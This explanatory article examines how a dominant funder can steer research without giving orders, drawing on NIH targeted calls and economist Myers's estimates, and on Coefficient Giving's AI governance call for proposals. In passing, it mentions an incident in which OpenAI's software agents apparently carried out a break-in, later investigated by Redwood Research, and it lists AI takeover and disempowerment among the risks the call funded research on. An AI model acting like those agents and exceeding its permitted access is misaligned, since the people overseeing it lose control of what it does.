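# How a Dominant Funder Shapes Research Questions Without Giving Instructions

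## What it means for a funder to shape research without giving orders

Governments pay for much of the world's research, and companies, universities and charitable foundations pay for most of the rest. Anyone who supplies that money has some influence over what researchers work on. The influence is obvious when a company commissions a study of its own product and sets the terms. It is harder to see in much of modern science, where funders invite applications, approve some of them and let the grantees run their own projects. Sociologists, economists and historians of science have tried for decades to determine whether such a funder changes a field's questions or merely finds people who were already asking them. The same issue has come up in AI governance, the study and practice of the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. The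 field's largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

### Dominant funders, orders and open calls

A dominant funder is one whose share of a field's money is so large that most researchers could not replace it. Dominance therefore depends more on what other funding researchers could get than on the funder's absolute size. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) interviewed Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving and put its 2025 spending at about a tenth of the Gates Foundation's. Smith also asked whether AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research, which helped to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's software agents in July 2026, would exist without philanthropy. Berger answered that this infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He has an interest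 in saying so, but Redwood did receive a single grant of $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and few other donors make grants that large for such work.

Explicit direction is an instruction or contract term that tells a grantee what to study or conclude. Examples include a clause requiring a survey of hospital infections and an email asking an author to drop a recommendation. General support, a grant that the recipient may spend on its own priorities, is at the opposite end of the range. Funders are aware of the difference. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger warned against the "strategic funder" who has all the answers and treats grantees "almost like subcontractors". The warning shows that funders can be tempted to direct grantees this way, but it isn't evidence of how often they do.

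A call for proposals, a funder's public invitation to apply for money on stated topics, is not explicit direction. Even when it describes the topics in great detail, nobody has to apply, and applicants still write their own research questions. (If the funder later adds a term to the grant agreement that fixes what the grantee must study, that term is explicit direction.) But researchers are less free not to apply where one funder dominates. *Governing Science* (Gläser and Laudel, 2016), a review of scholarship on how policy affects research content, observes that in fields dependent on outside grants, researchers compete for the chance to continue research at all.

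A call can also coincide with a large increase in spending. In a letter, Coefficient Giving credits one call with helping to raise its spending on technical AI safety, the engineering side of making AI systems behave as people intend, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. It also mentions a faster approval process and AI models good enough to make experiments more worthwhile, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from the call.

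### Three routes to the same publications

Selection is the simplest way for a funder to change a field without instructing anyone. The funder supports people who already ask the questions it values. Those people stay, hire and publish while others leave or work more slowly, so the field's mix of questions shifts even if no individual changes the questions they ask. Egeland and Pelopidas, who study nuclear policy think tanks, use the term "perspective filtering" for the way funding determines which views and questions get a platform.

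Adaptation is a change that researchers make in their questions, methods or wording to suit a funder. It is anticipatory self-censorship when they drop or soften a topic only because they expect the funder to dislike it. Wording is the easiest thing to change. Gläser and Laudel say window dressing plays an important part in attempts to win grants, but also conclude that the priorities and habits of funding councils push research towards mainstream, low-risk and applied topics. Researchers can also cope without changing topic. Laudel (2023), in *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, distinguishes four responses: changing the resource environment, finding ways to acquire money, finding ways to use it, and adapting the content of the research. A physicist short of money might keep the same question and look for another funder or make an old grant last longer.

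A funder can shape research through training. It pays for courses, fellowships and first jobs, where newcomers, who have no earlier research questions to give up, learn which problems matter. According to its letter, Coefficient Giving mostly funded early research centres and programmes to bring in talent when AI safety was a very small field. In 2019 it made a first grant of $250,000 to a student side project that grew into MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. But some of this apparent effect of training is selection, because MATS admits only 4 to 7% of applicants, and those it admits may well have settled on AI safety before anyone taught them anything.

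These routes are hard to tell apart from the outside, as an invented example shows. In a field of 200 researchers, 100 work on topic A and 100 on topic B, and all of them need a grant from the same funder. If the funder approves 60% of the proposals on A and 20% of those on B, selection alone produces 60 projects on A and 20 on B. The same counts result if the funder has no preference and approves 40% of all proposals, but half of the B researchers guess that it prefers A and switch before they apply, so that there are 150 proposals on A and 50 on B. They also result if nobody switches but 50 B researchers retire and are replaced by 50 graduates of a fellowship on topic A, and the funder again approves 40% of all proposals.

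Three-quarters of the publications are on A in every case, so counting them doesn't reveal what the same people would have studied with other money. Under selection, the grant winners would have studied what they study now, and the 120 researchers the funder refused, 40 on A and 80 on B, would have kept their topics. Under adaptation, fifty people would go back to B. The fellowship graduates are harder to compare because without the funder they might have become lawyers or software engineers, in which case the comparison has to include work outside the field.

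### Why funders delegate, and what the theory left out

Principal-agent theory explains fairly well why a funder with so much power would leave researchers alone at all. Political scientists took the theory from economics. It deals with arrangements in which one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, to do something that the principal cannot do or properly judge. Examples are a patient and a surgeon, or a research funder and a chemist. The funder cannot easily tell which applicants are capable before it awards a grant, or afterwards whether a project failed through bad luck, bad ideas or idleness. Detailed orders would help little, because a funder that cannot judge the work also cannot judge whether its orders are sensible.

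So the funder delegates. It asks other researchers to review proposals, looks at track records, reads progress reports and decides whether to renew grants. Delegation can have several layers. A government relies on a research council, which relies on reviewers and grantees, so the council is the government's agent and the scientists' principal. Private philanthropy has the same layers when a rich couple hands the choice of grants to professional staff.

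The political scientist Dietmar Braun argued in 1998 that funding agencies affect the cognitive development of science, meaning the problems, theories and methods a field takes up, not its size or organisation. This influence does not require orders, because agencies control funding that researchers need, and each decision about who gets it makes some lines of work easier to continue than others. Gläser and Laudel find Braun's theoretical case convincing but complain that nobody had since explored in depth how the influence occurs.

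Morris (2003) and Shove (2003) both objected that principal-agent theory cannot adequately account for how research councils are embedded in their surroundings. For example, when this year's judge on an ordinary review panel is next year's applicant, it is no longer obvious who the principal is.

The larger gap was in the evidence. Scholars had studied at length how panels choose among proposals, but most had either ignored changes in the content of research or treated them as a by-product of those choices. The few who asked about content relied mostly on interviews in which researchers described their own behaviour. Even if these accounts are accurate, they do not show whether many individual changes add up to a shift in the field or cancel out. Gläser and Laudel write that "we just do not know" about researchers who need grants and never win any.

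Laudel and Gläser (2014), in *Beyond breakthrough research*, studied individual researchers' choices because, they reason, funders can change the content of research only through researchers' own selection of problems, objects and approaches. They interviewed 40 researchers, 32 of whom held European Research Council grants, which are unusually large, long and flexible. Another four had applied and passed the quality threshold but received no money, and four in comparable positions had not applied. The interviewers discussed the content of the research before its funding, which made it harder for people to explain their work through a theory about money. They also asked what each person would have done had the proposal failed.

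That is the right question, but eight researchers make a small comparison group, and a grantee can only guess what would have happened without the grant. The study is still useful for its main conclusion, that some research important to a field's progress is hard to fund with common project grants, and that the spread of standardised grants appears to reduce the chances of unconventional projects in every discipline. A funder can therefore influence a field's research through the form of its grants, even if it has no view about topics.

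Changes in government policy offer a rougher comparison on a larger scale. In 2001 the Bush administration limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to existing cell lines but did not restrict other funding. Furman and colleagues, whose study Gläser and Laudel discuss, tracked publications and found that American research in this area declined until 2003 and recovered between 2004 and 2007. The recovery came from elite universities, which had easy access to non-federal funds, and from international collaboration. In France, a bioethics law required permission for all such research, regardless of who funded it, and researchers could not avoid it. Brunet and Dubois found that French work was smaller in scale than British work, more fragmented, and more tied to particular diseases. Both policies were open restrictions, so they cannot show how a funder's unspoken preferences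 affect research, but they do show that the effect of a restriction depends heavily on whether researchers have alternatives.

Researchers who have other funding can still be willing to follow a funder's priorities. When Leydesdorff and Gauthier compared national priority programmes in the 1990s, they found that Canadian scientists seemed to use the new money to continue their existing work, while Dutch scientists used it to expand in the directions the programmes favoured. The Dutch had more slack, such as lump-sum funding, and could afford to add something new. Researchers may therefore shift towards a funder's priorities because they are financially secure, not only because they need the money, so a list of publications alone is not a reliable sign of dependence.

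### One funder and five

The invented field with topics A and B also shows why the number of funders matters. With one funder, a proposal on A has a 60% chance of support and a proposal on B has a 20% chance, a ratio of 3 to 1. Suppose instead that five funders have the same leaning towards A but decide independently, and a researcher can apply to all of them. The probability that all five refuse a proposal is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1%, for A and 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, for B. The chances of support from at least one funder are then about 99% and 67%, a ratio of roughly 1.5 to 1.

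| Who decides | Support for A | Support for B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One funder | 60% | 20% | 3 to 1 |
| Two funders, independently | 84% | 36% | 2.3 to 1 |
| Five funders, independently | 99% | 67% | 1.5 to 1 |
| Five funders with one shared taste | 60% | 20% | 3 to 1 |

The pressure to adapt also falls when there are five funders instead of one. Switching from B to A triples a researcher's chance of a grant under one funder but raises it by about 50% under five.

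This assumes that the five funders judge proposals independently. If they share one taste, so that a proposal rejected by one would be rejected by all, a second application has no chance and the ratio goes back to 3 to 1. Funders can share a taste without coordinating. They may consult the same reviewers, and Travis and Collins found in 1991 that reviewers tend to favour their own scientific perspective, which they called "cognitive cronyism". Some arbitrariness in reviewing helps unpopular topics, because it gives rejected applicants a reason to try another funder.

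The example also overstates the benefit of having several funders a little, because five funders that approve proposals at the single funder's rates spend more money than one. If the five split the single funder's budget, each could approve only about 15% of the proposals on A and 5% of those on B. The overall chances of funding would then be about 56% for A and 23% for B, or 2.5 to 1. Independence still helps B, but much of the improvement in the table comes from the extra money.

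### Coefficient Giving and the donors who may join it

Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give away their fortune mainly through a foundation, Good Ventures. According to Tuna's account at Stanford PACS, Stanford University's centre on philanthropy, they chose not to hire their own foundation staff and instead worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to create the separate project that became Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures remains its largest source of money. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which a little over $200 million came from other donors. Smith puts its total so far at $7 billion and the expected figure for 2026 at $2 billion, although TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* adds that about half of the 2026 sum is a one-off allocation to global health charities. According to Forbes India's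 *Change agents*, Good Ventures still held about $10 billion and Moskovitz himself another $11 billion. Far more may come from the shares of AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and, along with the OpenAI Foundation, one of the two likely main channels for the new money.

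Researchers cannot yet apply for most of this money. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders can withdraw their pledge and that its value moves with the share price. OpenAI does not plan to list until next year, according to *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (Hürriyet Daily News).

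Whether the new donors would reduce one funder's influence over AI governance depends on how independently they choose what to fund. There is reason to doubt their independence. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* traces many ties between Anthropic and effective altruism, the movement for doing the most good per dollar that also shaped Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky, for example, co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei. (The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's primary funder.) Berger told Smith that his organisation is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that nobody knows what the company's donors will do, since they are just a collection of individuals. Whatever these donors turn out to want, applicants may adapt before finding out. Sarah Wolfolds,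 who studies non-profits at Cornell, told The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that she expects them to move their programmes "toward where the money is".

Much will depend on who picks the grants. An Anthropic employee who gives through Coefficient Giving and leaves the choice to its staff adds money but no independent judgment about what to fund. An employee who backs applicants Coefficient Giving has turned down can give topic B another chance of funding, even with a much smaller donation.

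## Targeted calls at the US National Institutes of Health

In the invented field with topics A and B, a researcher could switch topics freely. Real researchers have equipment, training and reputations that suit what they already study, so a funder may have to pay a lot to get them to switch. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government agency divided into institutes for cancer, mental health and other areas, funds more biomedical research than any other organisation. It supports projects that scientists propose on any medical topic and also sets money aside for topics it has picked itself. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses scientists' responses to this second kind of funding to make an unusually direct estimate of how much money it takes to change what they study.

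### Open competitions and narrow calls

For an investigator-initiated grant, a scientist proposes a project, a panel of other scientists scores it, and one of the NIH's institutes decides whether to fund it. The scientist can choose any topic that fits the NIH's broad mission of finding ways to prevent, detect, diagnose and treat disease.

The NIH's main targeted call is the request for applications (RFA). According to NIH's *Types of Funding Opportunity Announcements (FOAs)*, an RFA covers a well-defined scientific area and states the amount of money set aside, the expected number of awards and the deadline. In a 2019 article for the London School of Economics, Myers put the usual sum at $2 to $3 million and gave opioid abuse therapy and childhood brain tumours as examples of topics. The NIH convenes a separate panel for each call. Rejected applicants cannot reapply to the same call, but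 they can revise the proposal and enter it in the open competition.

The topics come partly from Congress, whose members attach requests for research on particular diseases to the NIH's annual budget. Hegde and Sampat found in 2015 that lobbying by disease groups was associated with more of these requests and, later, more grants. NIH staff have considerable discretion in how they respond. For example, when Congress asked for research on Zika after the outbreak of 2016 and 2017, the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a much broader call for countermeasures against various pathogens.

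NIH staff told Myers that most calls were instead meant to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency had no active grants. Thomas Insel, then director of the National Institute of Mental Health, likewise described the calls as a way to open up neglected fields and support risky work that might do badly in ordinary review. The NIH therefore tends to issue calls on topics that scientists are not choosing on their own, so the calls are a fairly hard test of how far money can change what scientists study.

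The table compares the open applications and the responses to calls that Myers used to study the effects of winning a grant. The figures are averages across applications.

| | Open competitions | Targeted calls |
|---|---|---|
| Applications in the same competition | 367 | 25 |
| Winners in the same competition | 159 | 9 |
| Chance of winning | 50% | 47% |
| Money requested over the whole grant | $1.86 million | $1.87 million |
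| New investigators | 26% | 20% |
| Studies involving human subjects | 38% | 60% |
| Studies involving children | 26% | 40% |

Applicants to calls asked for about as much money as other applicants and had slightly worse odds, so calls offered no obvious advantage. (The usual sum for a call, $2 to $3 million, is probably only the first year's money, because nine grants of the size requested would cost far more in total.) Proposals submitted to calls included many more studies of people and of children. But the table alone cannot show whether the calls changed anyone's plans or simply appealed to scientists who already did such studies.

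### How far a scientist is from a call

Economists have rarely been able to measure how a policy changes the direction of science, because they usually don't know what would have happened without it. Myers (2016) points out in *The Direction of Biomedical Science* that President Obama's BRAIN Initiative involved six federal agencies and more than twenty other organisations, and that it is unclear even which fields it affected. A request for applications (RFA) is much easier to study because it has a narrow topic, a known budget and a date.

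Myers also needed to know how much each scientist would have to change in order to answer each call. He compared the text of the call's objectives with the scientist's earlier publications, using the algorithm that finds related articles in PubMed, the US database of biomedical papers. It gives two documents a high score when both make heavy use of the same rare topics. In symbols, the similarity of documents a and b is

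Sim(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b), where w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1/f(j)).

The sum runs over all topics j. The term f(j) is how common topic j is in the whole literature, and λ(j, x) depends on how often topic j occurs in document x. If two topics occur equally often in both documents but one is a hundred times rarer in the literature, the rarer topic adds a hundred times as much to the score. Dengue as a shared topic therefore adds much more than cells.

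To illustrate the scores, Myers starts from a trial of a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys and picks three papers to represent what the same scientist might do next. The closest is a trial of a dengue vaccine, also in rhesus monkeys. The average next project is a DNA vaccine in monkeys against a virus related to HIV, and the furthest is a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses. The gap between one of these papers and the next is one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely values spread around their average. A change of one standard deviation is therefore modest, and an outsider might not notice it.

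In a text-based measure, scientists who only reword their work to suit a funder can appear to have changed topic. Myers reduces this problem by measuring scientists' starting points from their publications rather than their proposals, although they can reword publications too.

### The price of a change of direction

Myers used data on who applied to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. His model covers about 450 calls and 20.2 million pairs, each matching a scientist with a call they could have answered. According to the American Council on Science and Health's summary of an earlier version, the data run from 2002 to 2009. Scientists applied in only 5.5 of every 10,000 pairs, or roughly 11,000 times.

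Economists can work out how much extra pay makes up for an extra mile of commuting by studying many people's choices between worse-paid jobs near home and better-paid jobs far away. Myers applies the same reasoning to scientists, estimating how much the money in a call and the call's distance from a scientist's past work each affect the chance of applying. The ratio of the two effects gives the extra money needed to make up for each additional unit of distance.

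Competition complicates the estimate. A large sum attracts more applicants, which makes the call less attractive to each of them and hides part of the pull of the money. Myers deals with this in four steps:

1. He estimates each scientist's chance of applying from the sum on offer, the similarity score and other features of the call.
2. He uses the result to predict a probability of entry for every scientist.
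3. For each scientist he adds up everyone else's probabilities, which gives the number of rivals that person should expect.
4. He estimates the model again with expected rivals included.

This works only if one scientist's closeness to a call affects other scientists solely by making that person more likely to compete with them. That assumption would fail if, for instance, scientists close to the call told colleagues about it. The applicants Myers talked to did not suggest that this mattered.

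In one version of the model with expected rivals included, a one-standard-deviation increase in a scientist's similarity to a call raised the chance of applying by 17.5 in 10,000, while a one-standard-deviation increase in the money offered raised it by 4.1 in 10,000. Similarity therefore mattered about four times as much as money on this scale, and the ratio ranged from about three to nearly six when Myers measured similarity in other ways. Without the adjustment for rivals, the effect of money fell to 2.4 in 10,000. The importance of similarity is also visible in the raw data. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) shows that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, where scientists were still very unlikely to apply.

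Myers concludes that scientists need about four times as much expected funding (the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it) to accept a project one standard deviation further from their past work. If a scientist has an even chance of winning $1.9 million, a call that guaranteed success would only double the expected funding. To reach the fourfold increase, the NIH would also have to double the grant to $3.8 million.

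The fourfold figure was already in Myers's 2018 working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). In that abstract, Myers translated the figure into an extra $1 million a year. In his 2019 article, he estimated that a 30% change would cost roughly $4 million, more than the NIH awards through any of its common types of grant. Both dollar figures predate the published version, whose abstract mentions only "a substantial amount of funding in expectation".

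The two versions differ more on whether targeted calls are worthwhile. In 2018 Myers found that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were quite similar. By 2020 he thought the extra cost of targeted research might be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants. However, he found no clear difference between the two kinds of grant in the prestige of the journals where the scientists published.

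Scientists may still change direction often, despite these high estimates. Myers says that changes of 30% are common in his data, and few of the scientists who made them can have been paid $4 million to do so. People move because a result surprises them or a collaborator suggests something. The high price is for a move that the funder wants and the scientist would not otherwise make. It may also somewhat overstate the price of distance alone. If the NIH issues calls on topics that scientists dislike, some of them stay away for that reason rather than because the topic is far from their own.

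### What winners did afterwards

The figures so far concern who applies. Myers used a second comparison to test whether winning a grant from a call changed what scientists studied. NIH panels score proposals by scientific field, but the institutes fund them from separate budgets. When two proposals in the same field get the same score, one may be funded and the other rejected because the first went to an institute with more money or fewer strong proposals. Some scientists therefore won grants and others lost for reasons unrelated to the quality of their ideas.

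Myers applied this to 4,949 responses to calls and 29,488 open applications. When budget conditions were one standard deviation less favourable, the chance of winning fell by about 17 percentage points in the calls and 25 in the open competitions.

Winners published more than equally good losers, and their publications were closer to the topic of the call. This is firmer evidence than grantees' own guesses about what they would have done without the money, because it compares winners with similar people who lost. A call therefore does cause researchers to adapt, but both effects faded after four to five years. The grants in Myers's data paid out in total a little less than five times their first year's money, so the change of direction lasted about as long as the grant. Winners may have gone back to their old topics when the money ran out, or losers may have caught up by finding other money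 for the ideas they had proposed, including from the NIH's open competition.

Nearly all the scientists who read a call decide not to apply. The comparison includes only people who applied, so it can't show how a call affects the others.

### Selection with some adaptation

The results suggest that NIH calls work mainly by selection, attracting scientists who already work close to the topic and paying them to do more of it. The NIH can still change the mix of research this way, since these scientists would have done less on the topic with no grant or a different one. Established scientists who work on more distant topics are expensive to redirect, and even the grant winners' change of direction did not last.

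Taking money away seems to work faster than targeted calls. After the Bush administration limited stem cell funding, American stem cell research fell 30 to 40% behind foreign research, according to Myers. Scientists can ignore a call, but those who lose funding for a topic have to respond somehow.

Myers's estimates come from one agency in one decade, and NIH has since begun to change its approach. In *Introducing Highlighted Topics* (2025), NIH said it would concentrate on investigator-initiated research and issue fewer highly specific funding opportunities, and it repeated the plan for 2026. Its institutes now describe subjects that interest them on a website called Highlighted Topics, which listed more than 30 by March 2026 (NIH, 2026). Scientists apply to work on these topics through the broad competitions, and no money is set aside for any particular topic.

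If scientists' closeness to a topic matters as much as Myers found, the NIH may lose little among those already working near it, since a hint could be enough for them. Those further away would have even less reason to switch to it. The new system also leaves applicants to judge for themselves how much a highlighted topic improves their chances. Comparing applications from before and after the change could test both points, but the change is too recent for its effects to show up in publications.

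### Where moving may be cheaper

These estimates don't measure the cost of moving a student or a researcher in a field without laboratories. Both may be cheaper to move, but that is an inference from Myers's explanation of the price.

Equipment is one reason it is hard for biomedical scientists to change topic. A single laboratory instrument often costs more than $100,000, and a scientist who changes topic may need several new ones. Someone who writes about law or policy needs none, but would still find it hard to change because of their years of reading, their colleagues and their taste for certain questions. Myers illustrates his scale with economists who study drug companies, but he applies the NIH's figures to their papers, so the example is not evidence of how economists behave.

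Newcomers have less to give up, since they have no laboratory, few publications and often no settled speciality. But in biomedicine this helps a funder only slowly. Myers notes that a scientist may spend 5 to 15 years in training after a first degree, so people choose their careers long before they can answer a call. Goolsbee found in 1998 that when the US government raised its research spending by 10%, the wages of scientists in the areas it targeted rose by 4 to 5%, which suggests that more money did not quickly produce more scientists. Later work by Bound and colleagues did not find the same rise among academic scientists. A field that people can enter after a few months of preparation should respond faster.

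The table shows that new investigators, scientists who have not yet held a major NIH grant of their own, made up a smaller share of applicants to calls than of applicants to open competitions. This is a reason for caution in drawing conclusions about young scientists. New investigators may prefer to seek a first grant for the work they know best. Most have also spent a decade or more in research, so their behavior is weak evidence about students.

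The largest difference may be that scientists who ignored an NIH call could still propose a favourite topic in the agency's open competition, with about the same chance of success. Myers's price is the extra money a call has to offer to draw them away from that option. Where a dominant funder accepts proposals only on the topics in its call, a researcher who ignores it may have nowhere else to apply, and a much smaller grant could be enough to change that person's topic.

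## Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals

Coefficient Giving opened a call for AI governance proposals in July 2024, when it was called Open Philanthropy, and closed it on 25 January 2026. The call was the closest equivalent in AI governance to the NIH's open competition. Anyone in any country could apply, either independently or from a university, non-profit or company, so researchers with very different interests had reason to read it and wonder whether their work would qualify.

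*Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* (Julian Hazell, 2024) described a new call for proposals that the funder hoped to keep open indefinitely. It had no deadline or fixed budget. Staff read applications as they arrived and planned to support everything above their bar, the minimum good per dollar they expected of a grant. By October 2024 they had more applications than they could handle. They kept the call open but raised the bar, which meant rejecting some proposals they would have taken further in July.

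### Six subjects and one exclusion

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* lists six subject areas:

- Technical AI governance: technical methods that make rules for AI workable, such as tests of what a model can do, controls on computing power, and security for a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
- Policy development: government policies in enough detail for officials to debate and carry out.
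- Frontier company policy: practices for the companies that build the most advanced models, such as incident reporting and outside audits.
- International AI governance: ways for states to cooperate and reach agreements.
- Law: liability, antitrust and other legal questions, and the drafting of AI policies.
- Strategic analysis and threat modelling: research on how AI might cause a catastrophe, and on when and how quickly very powerful systems might arrive.

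These areas are broad enough to include a study of AI in courts or hospitals, but Open Philanthropy excluded work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". Its examples of such risks were AI systems that permanently disempower or kill humanity, AI that helps someone build biological weapons, and technological change so fast that it destabilises the world's institutions. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that many other projects could fit the six areas and help society to adopt AI well, but it was not seeking them through this call.

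Applicants began with an expression of interest, a form meant to take no more than an hour. Staff judged it mainly on the applicant's track record and strategic judgement, and on the project's theory of change, meaning a plausible account of how the work would make an AI catastrophe less likely or less severe. Applicants who passed this stage wrote a full proposal, and staff then looked more closely at risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. Most applicants rejected at the first stage got no feedback.

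### Transformative AI and sign uncertainty

*Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), Open Philanthropy's statement of priorities, explains the exclusion. The funder defined AI governance broadly but chose to concentrate on work that might improve the outcome of transformative AI, which it defined as software with at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution. This definition depends on the size of the effect, not on how intelligent the software is, so it would cover even a narrow system that caused a nuclear war by automating part of the command of nuclear weapons, but not one that wrongly refused a hundred thousand benefit claims.

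The statement also explains why Open Philanthropy did not back every policy aimed at transformative AI. It often faced sign uncertainty, meaning it did not know whether achieving a goal would do good or harm. For example, stricter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards.

To show how the risk of harm affects a grant's value, Open Philanthropy compared two $1 million grants, each with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. The first otherwise has no effect, so its expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units. The second also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, which reduces its expected benefit to 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units and doubles the cost per unit.

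The table adds an invented grant of the same size for research on a welfare agency that uses AI to decide which benefit claims to check for fraud. Suppose this grant has a 2% chance of producing the same benefit, because rules for welfare software might later become a model for rules on more dangerous systems. Suppose it also has a 1% chance of doing equal harm, because those rules might be a bad model.

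| Grant of $1 million | Chance of benefit | Chance of harm | Expected benefit | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can help or do nothing | 40% | 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| Can help, do nothing or do harm | 40% | 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |
| Invented welfare research | 2% | 1% | 1 unit | $1,000,000 |

The welfare research works out to forty times the cost per unit of the best grant. The chance that it does harm explains only part of the gap, since each unit would still cost $500,000 without it. The main problem is that the research will probably have no effect on transformative AI. The table also leaves out people who would get their benefits back, because helping them was not the purpose of this budget.

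Sign uncertainty, or doubt about whether a policy would help or harm, hurts a proposal more if it is relevant to catastrophic risk and recommends something definite. Someone who proposes a new law has to persuade staff that governments might adopt it and that it would help in the long run. In 2020 Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of goals it considered worth pursuing, because its staff's expectations were still changing. It favoured research on which goals would help, work on a few goals staff had become confident in, training for newcomers, and advice to governments and companies. Outsiders could not easily guess which policies staff considered promising.

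### Hints about what would succeed

The 2024 call gave applicants more guidance. Open Philanthropy wrote that familiarity with the broad perspective behind its AI grants would "likely improve applicants' odds of success", and it suggested eleven readings. These included *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and a review of research on when transformative AI might arrive. Some came from the funder itself, such as the *Most Important Century* series by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky and a list of research that its AI governance team had found valuable.

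Another list gave seven papers as examples of research that grants could fund. They cover trends in computing power, the semiconductor supply chain, chips with built-in controls, tests for extreme risks, the regulation of frontier AI, the unexpected abilities of language models, and liability law. None is about public services. Two of the seven are also on the suggested reading list, so they both explained the funder's perspective and served as examples of fundable work. Open Philanthropy stressed that no short list could cover everything it might support, but a busy applicant who wants to know what a funder likes will probably look at the examples first.

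The remark about familiarity is useful to outsiders, who might not otherwise know what they lack. It also gives them a reason to read this literature. Some may come to share the funder's worries, some may learn enough of the vocabulary to write a better application, and others may conclude that the call is not for them.

The criterion of strategic judgement has a similar effect. Open Philanthropy looked for "reasoning transparency", which roughly means making clear how sure one is and why, and for people who are "scope sensitive", meaning they give more weight to problems that affect more people. A good sociologist may have both habits without having used either term.

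Open Philanthropy was willing to fund independent researchers, but generally preferred research at or in close collaboration with a think tank, academic laboratory or similar institution that could help plan, carry out and publicise it. It discouraged new organisations with broad aims. These are ordinary precautions for a funder that can't watch the work closely, and the preference for established institutions had little to do with subject matter. But they also mean that an unusual idea usually needs an institution's support before it reaches the funder, and the institution may have its own view of what is worth pursuing.

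Open Philanthropy set a higher standard for general support than for project grants. It expected an organisation seeking general support to have already succeeded at work similar to what it planned, in an area directly relevant to the proposal. Organisations that wanted to try something different were better off asking for a project grant. The money with the fewest conditions therefore went to organisations that had already shown they would spend it on work the funder valued.

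Open Philanthropy typically preferred to make a first grant of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one to two years and then consider renewal. Good Ventures' *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change — AI Governance Initiatives* records a similar grant from November 2024, of $636,000 over two years, for governance papers, roundtables and policy briefings. The record doesn't mention the call for proposals, so the institute may not have got the money through it.

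### A proposal about welfare fraud

Suppose a lecturer in public administration wants to do the welfare research. She plans to find out which claimants the software wrongly flags, how long they go without money, and whether their appeals succeed. She needs $150,000 a year for two years.

The lecturer may well give up when she reaches the exclusion. Her topic fits under law or policy development, but wrongly withheld benefits are not a global catastrophe. If she gives up, the funder never learns that she considered applying, and she won't appear in any count of rejected proposals.

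If she continues, she has to write a theory of change, which is where her question is most likely to shift. She could present the agency as a case study of how officials supervise an automated system they don't fully understand, and when they overrule it. This version would be honest, since the answer may well matter for more powerful systems. Open Philanthropy suggested historical case studies and comparisons with high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control, which run hazardous operations with very few accidents. She would still visit the same agency and study the same software, but she would spend most of her time interviewing officials instead of claimants, and she might not find out who had lost money.

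Her track record would be less of a problem, because Open Philanthropy asked for someone who had produced high-quality research, and she has. She might still add an adviser from AI governance to make up for her inexperience in the field, and the adviser would probably have suggestions about the questions.

The lecturer's budget is too small, because the call directed projects under $200,000 a year to other funders first, although applicants could return if those funders turned them down. She could look for a smaller grant elsewhere or enlarge the project, perhaps by adding a comparison with how AI companies respond to warnings about their own models. That would suit the section on frontier company policy well, and might easily become the main part of the research.

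A welfare rights organisation with the same idea could apply for general support, which would let it keep the original question. But its past successes would be in welfare rights, and the funder wanted successes relevant to catastrophic risk.

If staff turned down the expression of interest, the lecturer probably wouldn't find out why. They might have disliked the topic or the method, or had no time after October 2024. If she tried again, she would have to guess the reason, and she might change more than anyone at the funder wanted.

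Her example shows where the call puts pressure on a proposal, but not how many real applicants changed their plans in response. Measuring that would require their rejected applications and some record of what they had planned before they read the call. The call's influence also depends heavily on the applicant's job. A lecturer has a salary and can ask a national research council to fund welfare research, so she can ignore the call. A think-tank researcher whose salary comes from grants may not have that choice. Myers found that switching topics is expensive for biomedical scientists, but the lecturer could turn her proposal into one on human oversight in a few weeks, using skills she already has.

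### How much disagreement the call allowed

Open Philanthropy expected many strong applicants to hold views that differed significantly from those of most of its AI staff, and added that the staff disagreed with each other on many points. Under its description of suitable research, a project could examine the strength of the evidence for an important claim about AI risk, or argue that a current policy proposal was unworkable or unwise. The call allowed applicants to reach any conclusion, including that the danger of an AI takeover is slight, as long as their research question was about catastrophic risk.

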